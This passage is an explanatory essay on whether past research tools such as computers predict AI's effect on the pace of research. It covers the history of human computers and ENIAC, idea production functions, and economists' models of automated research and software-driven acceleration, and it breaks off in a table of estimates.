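# Do past research tools predict what AI will do to the pace of research? Tools that help researchers and machines that replace them

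## The argument from past tools and the reply to it

Research tools are the instruments, machines and programs that people use to answer questions, such as microscopes and computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is already one of them. Some forecasters expect it to supply research labor as well, which is the thinking and doing that turns questions into results, whether a person or a machine does it. Some economists and computer scientists argue that AI is the latest in a long line of tools, and that since the earlier ones did not visibly speed up research or economic growth, AI probably won't either. Others argue that the earlier tools are a poor guide because each of them needed a researcher to use it.

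### The case from past tools

Computers are the obvious test, since few tools have ever improved so much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, sets two figures side by side. A desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating, as people had access to in the 1970s. US growth, meanwhile, has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. As a list of premises, the skeptical argument runs:

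1. Since the early 1970s the computing power at one person's disposal has grown about 100 million-fold.
2. Researchers used that computing power, yet US income per person went on growing at about 2 percent a year.
3. So a vast increase in computing power did not raise the rate of growth.
4. AI is more computing power, with better programs.
5. So, without strong evidence to the contrary, nobody should expect AI to raise the rate of growth.

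Electricity, antibiotics and the internet fit the same pattern. According to the published version of Jones's essay, quoted in the blog Conversable Economist (2026), many of these inventions "automated some of the tasks involved in creating new ideas", for example through better scientific instruments. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because growth stayed at 2 percent even though these inventions automated part of research itself.

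Several writers make roughly this argument. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses as its baseline the record of the world's leading economy, where trend growth per person has never passed 3 percent a year. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies an older puzzle to biomedical research. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after a lag of more than a decade and only once organizations had changed how they worked.

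Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology," and restated it later that year in their newsletter of the same name. They argue that a long causal chain separates what an AI system can do from any effect on society, and that many of the limits lie outside the system, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This argument differs from the five premises above and does not use the growth series. They compare AI to electricity and reject the label of AI skeptics. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

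Income per person measures research only indirectly, but *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, collects evidence that more direct measures show the same pattern. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. In one analysis they cite, 90 percent of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 dated from the preceding 20 years; by 2015 the share was 50 percent. That could mean that great discoveries come more slowly, or just that committees take longer to recognize them. A popular measure of how "disruptive" a paper is also rates AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as not disruptive, which casts some doubt on the measure. The evidence from science is therefore weaker than the growth figures.

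Computers may have sped up research even though the growth rate stayed flat. In the talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggested that ideas get harder to find and that each big invention kept growth from falling. An economy with only the steam engine or only electricity, in this account, would soon have run into diminishing returns. If so, computers did speed up research compared with what would have happened without them, and AI might be the next invention that holds growth at 2 percent for another 50 years. Jones called this the pessimistic view and leaned toward a larger change over about 25 years.

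### The reply

People who expect AI to break the pattern mostly accept the figures. They deny that AI is just more of what computers were:

1. New ideas come from research labor, and until now only people could supply all of it.
2. Computers raised the output of each researcher but did not add researchers.
3. The number of researchers depends on the number of people, and cheaper machines do not produce more people.
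4. AI could do a researcher's work itself, and anyone with enough chips and electricity could run more copies.
5. So AI could raise the pace of research even though computers did not.

Tom Davidson worked out much of the economics in a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarize his argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They say he argued that machines that can replace labor could bring back the accelerating growth that ended around 1900 with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families.

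The most vivid version is a thought experiment in Karnofsky's *The Duplicator*, which draws on Davidson's report. It imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies a person. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing method CRISPR, has more ideas for experiments than time to run them. Copies of Doudna could run the rest, or take up physics. In Karnofsky's account, for most of history new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who then had more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and a duplicator would restore it. A sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, extends the idea to minds that run as software, which a computer could copy like any other program.

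Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, make the same point in economic terms. They describe AI as an "accumulable" substitute for labor, meaning that people can increase the stock of it by reinvesting what they produce. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but it can't increase the number of working-age people in the same way. A developer can also pay for training once, pick the best system and run many copies of it.

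The two sides' conclusions also depend heavily on where in history they start. A skeptic who starts in 1870 sees steady growth through one invention after another. Karnofsky starts 5,000 years ago and sees growth that sped up for as long as higher output led to a larger population. Economists still dispute how well the ancient data fit that account, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

### Complements and substitutes

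The difference between a computer and a copied researcher is an example of the distinction economists draw between complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a second car is more useful to a household with two drivers than to a household with one. Two inputs are substitutes when one can take the other's place, as cooking oil can replace butter in a frying pan.

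Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For left and right shoes σ is 0, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they become. A σ below 1 means the inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, and a σ above 1 means they are substitutes. If butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to oil and cooks respond by using about 20 percent less butter for each liter of oil, σ is about 2.

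Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital (machines, buildings and the like) and labor across the US economy. This means that when machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use roughly 4.5 to 8.7 percent more machinery per worker. The extra quantity does not make up for the lower price, so the share of spending that goes to machines falls.

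Computers have behaved like this. In Jones's figures, the share of US GDP that went to computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent during the 1990s, then fell to about 2 percent over the next 25 years, even as computer use spread. If computers had been good substitutes for workers, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them as the price dropped. But these figures cover the whole economy, and research is a small part of it. They also come from a period when no machine could do a researcher's whole job, so they are weak evidence about a machine that could.

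### From researchers to ideas

To get from the number of researchers to the pace of research, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the research input and the ideas already found. A common form is:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas found so far. Economists usually measure it as the level of technology, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.
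- dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive.
- R is the research input: the number of researchers, or of machines that do the same work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas; below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At 0, a given research effort always yields the same percentage improvement; above 0, the percentage shrinks as the stock of ideas grows.
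- δ (delta) covers everything else that affects researchers' output, including their tools.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β). When β is above 0, A^(−β) shrinks as A grows, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires R to keep growing, and in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Erdil and Besiroglu put this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy, a value they take from work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. At that value, if research input grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by about 1 percent a year. Each time technology doubles, the economy needs nearly nine times as much research input to keep technology growing at the same rate.

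Suppose a new instrument doubles every researcher's output once, which doubles δ. Growth doubles at first, but the easier ideas run out sooner and growth gradually falls back toward its old rate. The economy ends up richer than it would otherwise have been but grows no faster. This result depends on β. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses an older form of the equation, in which β is 0, λ is 1 and a better tool raises growth permanently. But in that form more researchers would also raise growth permanently, and the long rise in the number of researchers has not had that effect.

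The number of researchers has grown for decades, so it is inaccurate to say, as people often do when they make this reply, that computers served a "fixed pool" of researchers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, Bloom and co-authors found that output per researcher fell enough to cancel the increase. The pattern also holds within semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, where the measures of progress are chip density, crop yields and life expectancy.

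A country can increase its supply of researchers by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. A faster computer makes each researcher more effective but does not increase the number of researchers.

### What the reply depends on

The reply holds up only if three claims are true:

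1. Past tools did not substitute for researchers.
2. AI can.
3. Substitution changes the pace of research.

The skeptics' figure of a 100 million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s works out at about 40 percent a year. If computing power had counted as research input as people do, R would eventually have grown at about that rate, and with a ratio of 0.32, technology would eventually have grown by more than 10 percent a year. Technology grew nowhere near that fast, so either the equation is badly wrong or computers were not substitutes for researchers.

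Past tools did replace people at particular tasks, including the human computers who once did calculations for a living. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machine productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. They see the main benefit of automation as moving tasks from people, whose productivity grows slowly, to machines, whose productivity grows faster. The claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that past tools took over some of a researcher's tasks and left others, like choosing which question to ask, to people.

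People disagree most about whether AI will take over those as well. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Narayanan separates technologies that amplify people from technologies that replace them and puts AI among the amplifiers. The main example is programming. Since the days of machine code, successive tools have each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, and employment in software engineering has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. Narayanan expects knowledge workers to end up like crane operators, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and the person in control.

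The record of past tools is striking, but it covers tools that helped researchers rather than replaced them. People who make the reply would say that it cannot settle what happens when a machine can do the researcher's own job. Agrawal and colleagues also treat AI as a tool, because they assume that human judgment will remain indispensable in parts of science for the next ten years or so. They do not rule out machines with human-level judgment after that.

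Even AI that could fully replace human researchers would be limited by the available hardware. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. That limit would rise as more chips were made.

Economists disagree about the last claim partly because they model different effects of AI. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Jones with Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add at most 0.9 percent to GDP over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate covers machines taking over tasks in the production of goods and services. It leaves out changes to the process of science, which he considers unlikely within the decade. Jones considers the case where machines produce ideas, so that the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth. He now expects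 any acceleration to be gradual because of weak links, which are tasks that hold back total output however well the others go.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection: extra research labor might not help at all. They doubt that ideas are running out, since new tools and fields keep opening up new problems. They suspect that part of the slowdown comes from the volume of research itself. A scientist can read only so many papers, so when there are too many, attention goes to work that is already famous and unusual ideas get lost. Making papers easier to produce would then make things worse, like adding lanes to a highway that leads to a toll booth. This objection is strongest while people have to do the reading, because their attention sets the limit. If machines could also read the papers and pick out the unusual ideas worth pursuing, the limit would move, but that would require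 them to take over judgment as well as production.

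## Electronic computers and the people they replaced

Until about 1945, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Many of them worked in research, and electronic machines eventually took over their entire occupation. Their history is therefore a good test of the claim that past tools did not substitute for researchers.

### Calculation as a research job

David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* is a history of these workers. Some of the earliest worked on Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for sailors. From 1767, they followed written instructions with blanks for the answers. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, devised the instructions, according to *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, a review of Grier's book in Times Higher Education. Another review, in The New Atlantis, describes factory-style computing at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich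 and at the Bureau du Cadastre in Paris, which did calculations for the new metric system.

The largest computing organization in the world was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. It had about 450 staff at its peak and produced 37 volumes of tables of logarithms, exponentials and other functions. Its mathematicians broke each calculation into steps so simple that people with little schooling could do them. According to *Prehistory*, a history page by the US standards agency NIST, most workers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two did division. Because many of them did not understand negative numbers, they used black and red pencils and followed a rule written on the wall that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. If a sum mixed the colors,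 they passed the sheet to Group 2.

Gertrude Blanch led a planning committee that designed the methods behind the worksheets. She had a PhD in mathematics but had not found a job as a mathematician. In Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), Grier said the people in charge had advanced degrees but could not get mathematical jobs during the Depression because they were women, Jewish, Black or disabled.

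At the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research center of NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), engineers originally did their own calculations. In 1935 Langley started a pool of five women to do this work. Langley had 75 of these human computers in 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946 (McLennan and Gainer 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*). During a wind-tunnel test, a camera photographed liquid-filled tubes that showed the air pressure at different points. The women read the levels off the film, did the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results. The graphs were checked for errors and returned to the engineers, who used them to design the next test.

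A 1942 document on the system praised the computers for doing more in a morning than an engineer could finish alone in a day. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600.

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland employed the human computers whose work led directly to the electronic machine. The laboratory produced firing tables, which gunners used to find the angle at which to fire to hit a target at a given distance. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table. Work piled up when the United States entered the Second World War, and in 1942 the laboratory opened a second computing branch at the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia (U.S. Army Ordnance Corps, *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, 1961). According to Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999),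 nearly 200 young women worked on these calculations during the war.

Kathleen McNulty, one of the first women at the Moore School, described how a human computer worked out a shell's position at every tenth of a second. Each step took about 15 multiplications and a square root, so a 60-second flight would take 600 steps and about 9,000 multiplications. Near the speed of sound, where a shell wobbles, the computer might have to use steps of a hundredth of a second. She checked her work every four lines with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for finding the area under a curve.

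The Army soon ran short of people who could do this. In Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC*, Lila Todd, a supervisor, recalled that the laboratory first hired women with mathematics degrees, then graduates in other subjects with some mathematics, and finally high school graduates. Her unit grew to eight sections with about 80 women and three men. Herman Goldstine, the Army mathematician who oversaw the work, told Light that they had "used up all of the civil service women" they could find. The shortage of people limited the work, and AI is supposed to remove the same kind of limit for research as a whole.

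The Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos also had a hand-computing group, which recruited scientists' wives early on. Light mentions Mici Teller and Kay Manley, whose husbands were physicists there, among the women who did calculations for the bomb's design. Some of the group had degrees in mathematics and others had little technical background.

### From 20 hours to 30 seconds

The Moore School built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate the firing tables faster. The Army already had a machine that was faster than hand calculation, the differential analyzer, which solved equations with moving parts. In *The ENIAC Story*, Weik (1961) compares the three methods on the same job, calculating the path of a shell that flies for 60 seconds.

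| Method | Time for one trajectory | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person with a desk calculator | About 20 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyzer | 15 minutes | 80 times |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 2,400 times |

Accounts differ on how long a person took to calculate a trajectory by hand. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast as a person. ENIAC finished the calculation before a real shell would have landed.

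These timings leave out the preparation. At first, people programmed ENIAC by setting switches and plugging in cables, and Weik reports that a new problem took weeks of set-up and checking. If the set-up took two 40-hour weeks, one person with a desk calculator would have finished a single trajectory 60 hours before the machine. For 1,000 trajectories with the same set-up, the person would need 20,000 hours and the machine about 88, making the machine about 225 times as fast rather than 2,400 times. In 1948 the Army converted ENIAC to run from stored instructions, which saved much of the time needed to switch between problems.

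The occupation disappeared much more slowly than the difference in speed might suggest. ENIAC had its public debut in February 1946. IBM began selling its Model 701 in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all the number-crunching, according to a review of Grier's book in The Christian Science Monitor. Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer as late as 1967, and human computers worked there into the 1970s. So a machine more than 1,000 times as fast took around 20 years to replace most of the people, and longer to replace the rest.

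One reason is that there were few machines. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *50 Years of Army Computing*, the Ballistic Research Laboratory was briefly the world's largest computer center in 1952, with three computers. ENIAC was also hard to use for anything but trajectories because its electronic memory held only 20 numbers, and it often broke down in its first years at the laboratory.

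### What became of the computers

Some of the human computers became the first programmers. In 1945 Goldstine chose six of them from the Moore School to operate ENIAC: Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Kathleen McNulty, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. The machine had no manual yet, and McNulty recalled that somebody handed them a stack of wiring diagrams and told them to figure out how it worked and then how to program it. The engineers had expected programming to be clerical work, but the women learned to trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube.

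Jennings and Snyder wrote the trajectory program for the 1946 demonstration. The night before, it ran correctly except that it kept computing after the shell should have hit the ground. Snyder worked out the cause overnight and fixed it the next morning by flipping one switch.

Several of the women had long careers in the new field. Snyder, later Holberton, wrote much of the software for the first UNIVAC, which the US Census Bureau bought. She retired in 1983. Lila Todd, later Butler, programmed ENIAC and its successors until 1979. At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan ran the West Area Computing Unit, where Black women worked separately from their white colleagues. Langley disbanded the unit in May 1958 and moved ten women to other branches, according to the National Archives' *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson to all NACA Installations*. Vaughan worked as a programmer until 1971.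 Darden moved from computing to research on sonic booms and became an engineer with a PhD.

The histories follow individuals like these, so they don't show what share of all computers became programmers. Many computers lost their jobs when the government dropped most of its wartime research projects in 1945, and by the next year men back from military service had taken most of the open computing jobs at the National Bureau of Standards, Light reports. ENIAC had barely started running, so these losses had little to do with automation.

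Programming was a new occupation, and its later growth is Narayanan's main example of technology amplifying people. The computer ended one research job and created another, and at first the same women did both. Whether computers seem to complement people or replace them therefore depends on whether one studies the programmers or the adders in New York.

### What computers did to the pace of science

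Computers could have sped up science by freeing the people who did calculations to do other research. Judging by Langley's staffing, this gain was probably small. The laboratory had 3,220 employees in 1945. Even if all of the roughly 400 women it had trained for this work by 1946 had been working there at once, they would have made up only about an eighth of the staff. Moving them all to other research would have given the rest of the workforce a one-time increase of about 14 percent.

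The larger effect came from calculations that people could not have done by hand in any reasonable time. ENIAC's first real problem was testing a design for a hydrogen bomb, not computing firing tables. Two Los Alamos physicists, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, ran the test in 1945. Light reports that the job took a million punch cards and that within a month they had found several flaws in the design. Scientists later used the machine to study cosmic rays, design wind tunnels and predict the weather.

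Weather forecasting shows the difference in scale. A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how the air in each block will affect its neighbors, one time step after another. The meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues ran the first such forecasts on a computer, ENIAC, in 1950. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes an estimate that doing the calculations for even the earliest numerical models by hand would have taken 204,800 people. That is about 455 times the staff of the Mathematical Tables Project at its peak.

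Other methods were also impractical without a machine. Monte Carlo simulation, which Los Alamos scientists developed in the late 1940s, estimates an answer by running a calculation many times with random numbers. It can be used, for example, to follow the possible paths of neutrons through a bomb. Crystallographers work out the positions of a molecule's atoms from the way it scatters X-rays, which takes a huge amount of arithmetic for a large molecule. John Kendrew's group in Cambridge used an early computer in the 1950s to find the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle.

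No one has measured how much computers sped up science as a whole. Doing so would require an agreed measure of scientific progress and an estimate of what scientists would have achieved without computers. More narrowly, Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and asked how closely the two moved together.

| Field | What they measured | Change with 10 times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
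|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction | Error in US temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36°F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 per forecast length |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |
| Chess | Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
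| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |

The column of percentages gives the share of the variation in performance that a straight line can account for when computing power is the only input. This is not the share of progress that computers caused, because anything that improved steadily alongside the computers would make computing power look more important in this kind of analysis. For example, the average error of a three-day US forecast fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017, but forecasters also gained better satellites, sensors and equations over those decades.

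Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that such data would not normally establish a cause, so they rely instead on experiments within each field. For instance, US forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. They also note that organizations paid hundreds of millions of dollars for these computers, presumably because the computers worked. Both are good reasons to believe that computing power helped, but neither shows that it accounts for 94 percent of the improvement rather than, say, half.

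Some of the results are also much weaker than others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could get computing figures for only five systems, including two versions of AlphaFold. For oil, they dropped three of the four companies they planned to study because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. The weather result is the strongest of the three for science because it rests on decades of records from a single agency.

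In every field, performance improved by roughly equal steps each time computing power grew tenfold. This pattern matters more for the argument about growth than the exact percentages. US weather forecasters' computing power grew by about 50 percent a year, or tenfold about every six years, so their forecasts improved by about a third of a degree every six years. To double that pace, computing power would have had to grow by about 125 percent a year.

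The skeptics' growth figures look similar, with computing power increasing enormously while progress continued at a steady rate. That pattern can occur even when computers are important. In weather forecasting, if the estimates are roughly right, forecasts would have improved much more slowly had computing power stopped growing in 1972. Thompson and colleagues also cite research that credits information technology with more than a third of US productivity growth since 1974. This fits Jones's suggestion that each big invention kept growth from falling.

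Oil exploration is the clearest example, because companies drill the easiest sites first. With fixed computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by about 14 percentage points a year. Its computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which added about 10 points a year by the same estimates. BP needed ever faster computers to offset most of the decline, much as an economy needs more and more research to keep growing when ideas get harder to find.

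### Replacing a task and replacing a researcher

A machine replaces a task when it does one step of the research and nobody has to do that step by hand. It replaces a researcher when it can do every step that the person would have done, including deciding what to do next. A firing table took at least five steps:

1. Officers decided which gun and shell needed a table.
2. Staff at the proving ground fired test rounds and measured the results.
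3. Mathematicians chose the equations and a method for solving them.
4. Computers calculated the trajectories.
5. Someone checked the numbers and decided whether they were good enough to use.

ENIAC took over the fourth step. People went on doing the others, and they also had to translate the mathematics into a program.

Past tools therefore replaced people in some research work as well as complementing them. Electronic computers were close to perfect substitutes for human computers in calculation, with an elasticity of substitution far above 1. But calculation as a whole complemented the rest of the work, since a thousand extra trajectories were of no use to the Army without test firings to base them on.

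The history of electronic computers gives skeptics some support. Computers did calculations, an essential research task, more than 1,000 times as fast as a person, and manufacturers could build as many machines as customers would pay for. They ended an occupation, yet economic growth did not visibly speed up. Evidence that AI can replace people at some research tasks, even important ones, is therefore not enough to show that it will speed up growth. How much partial replacement can add depends on the tasks that remain.

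People who expect AI to break the pattern can reply that scientists using ENIAC still chose the problems and interpreted the results. Its history cannot show what would happen if machines did those tasks too.

Whether a machine replaces a worker or only a task also depends on how an employer divides the work. The adders in New York did a single task, so a machine that added could do their whole job. Blanch's job combined many tasks, and the same machine would have given her more to plan. An AI system that took over a scientist's tasks one at a time might look like a tool for scientists, as ENIAC was, for years until it could do all of them.

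Calculation was unusually easy to hand over to machines because people had already written down how to do it, which nobody had done for choosing a good research problem. Maskelyne's instructions and Blanch's worksheets left so little to judgment that a person could follow them without understanding the mathematics, and a machine could carry out the same steps.

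## What happens to growth if machines do all the research

ENIAC took over one step in making a firing table and left the other steps to people. Under full automation of research, machines would do every step in every field, so no human task would limit output. In economists' standard equation, technology could then grow faster and faster, but growth could also fade away. The outcome depends on whether progress adds research labor faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

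### What a tool does to growth

In the idea production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. If the number of human researchers grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β percent a year. With the US ratio λ/β of 0.32, technology grows by about 1 percent a year when n is 3.

A one-time doubling of every researcher's output speeds up growth only temporarily. If λ is 1, growth jumps from about 1 percent to about 2 percent, but half of the extra growth is gone after about 14 years and nine-tenths after about 57. Technology ends up about 25 percent higher than it would have been, because 2 to the power of 0.32 is about 1.25. Economists call a lasting gain without faster long-run growth a level effect.

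A tool that keeps improving raises long-run growth, which economists call a growth effect. If it increases researchers' output by h percent a year, research input grows by n + h percent a year and technology grows by λ(n + h)/β. At the US ratio, an improvement of 2 percent a year adds about 0.64 percentage points to growth for as long as it continues. Growth doesn't accelerate, because the improvement adds the same amount every year. Computers may have affected growth this way.

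### When progress adds researchers

With either kind of tool, the supply of researchers still depends on the population. With machines, technological progress itself can increase the supply of research labor. In the simplest version, machines do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips:

R = c A^η Z

- Z is the stock of chips.
- c is a constant that converts chips into researchers.
- η (eta) measures how much more research the same chips can do as technology improves. At 1, a 1 percent improvement in technology gives 1 percent more research labor.

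This form comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), where A is the level of AI technology. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. A more efficient program needs fewer chips, so the same data center can run more AI researchers.

The growth rate of technology is δ R^λ A^(−β). Putting the machines into it gives:

growth rate = δ (cZ)^λ A^(λη − β)

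Everything except A is now constant, so the path of growth depends on the sign of λη − β. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. The chips can then do η percent more research, which raises the growth rate by λη percent. The same improvement makes the next ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. If λη is larger than β, growth accelerates. If it is smaller, growth slows toward zero, because nothing else in the equation adds researchers.

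This difference strongly affects how long technology takes to double. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λη) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

| λη | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to grow about a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
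| 1.2 | 13 percent shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

With λη at 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into about 7.7 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. While it holds, a modest difference in λη determines whether a million-fold improvement takes less than a decade or a century.

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate by itself can still amplify growth from other sources. Suppose the stock of chips grows by z percent a year. When λη is below β, technology settles at a growth rate of λz/(β − λη). With β at 1 and λη at 0.8, that is five times the rate the same chips would produce if progress did not make AI researchers more efficient. Full automation could therefore have a large effect even if λη were slightly below β.

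### What economists have built on this

Much of the later work follows a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In the model, work consists of tasks that complement one another, and capital, such as machines, does the automated ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth because, as Tadepalli explains, fast progress on some tasks cannot keep overall growth going if essential tasks lag behind.

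Capital adds a second loop, because a richer economy can buy more machines. Suppose that a constant number of people make goods, machines do all the research, and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on more of these machines. When technology doubles, output doubles, and in time so does the number of machines. Growth then accelerates if λ(1 + η) is larger than β. With the US ratio of 0.32, this would happen only if each machine also did at least 2.1 percent more research for every 1 percent improvement in technology. Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee explosive growth, even when a growing economy can keep buying more machines.

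If machines also made the goods, including more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit output. In their survey of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat it as a robust result that automating production alone would have a dramatic effect.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for the task. Machines move up this ranking at a steady pace, much as chips have improved under Moore's Law. If the brain's finite computing power limits how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually become able to do them all. Otherwise, some work always remains for people.

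Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 5 years and after 20, based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They compared both scenarios with a business-as-usual case in which output grows about as fast as it has in rich countries over the past century. Growth was about ten times faster in the AGI scenarios, and wages collapsed as the economy approached full automation.

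These simulations are weak evidence about automated research, since the faster growth comes mainly from machines replacing workers in production. The model also takes the pace of automation as given, so AI cannot speed up its own development in it. In one extension, Korinek and Suh add a sector that produces innovations. Enough automation there can lead to a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, they add resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, which can hold growth back until the economy stagnates, however much labor the machines provide.

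### Software alone

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the case closest to the equation with fixed chips. It assumes that AI can do all the work of AI research and holds the stock of chips constant, so further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating under these conditions, without additional human researchers.

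They explain the mechanism with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doubling takes:

- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 and the third 18. Two researchers finish the second in 3 months, and four researchers finish the third in 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.
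- If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second needs 3 papers and two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and in the model they all fit into 8 months.

The dividing line between the two versions is a doubling in the number of papers. Ideas get harder to find in both, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out explosive growth. They rule it out only if they outweigh the growth in the number of researchers.

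Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Tadepalli shows that r corresponds to λη/β, so this is the same condition as before. But r is easier to measure, because researchers can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort instead of finding λ, η and β separately.

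Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together give about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months, so r would have to fall before then.

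They also expect automation to add a great deal of research labor at the start, because training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy. In 2025, they estimated that the chips used to train such a system could afterward run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years millions. They guessed that this extra labor could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Even if the loop then faded, progress would first be fast for a while, as with the tool that doubles every researcher's output.

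### Is software above the threshold?

Eth and Davidson drew most of their estimates of r from work by Epoch AI. Tadepalli's comparison adds later estimates, including two by Ho and Whitfill from 2025.

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Efficiency of AI systems, mainly in use (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming, a method for optimization | 1.1 | |
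| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
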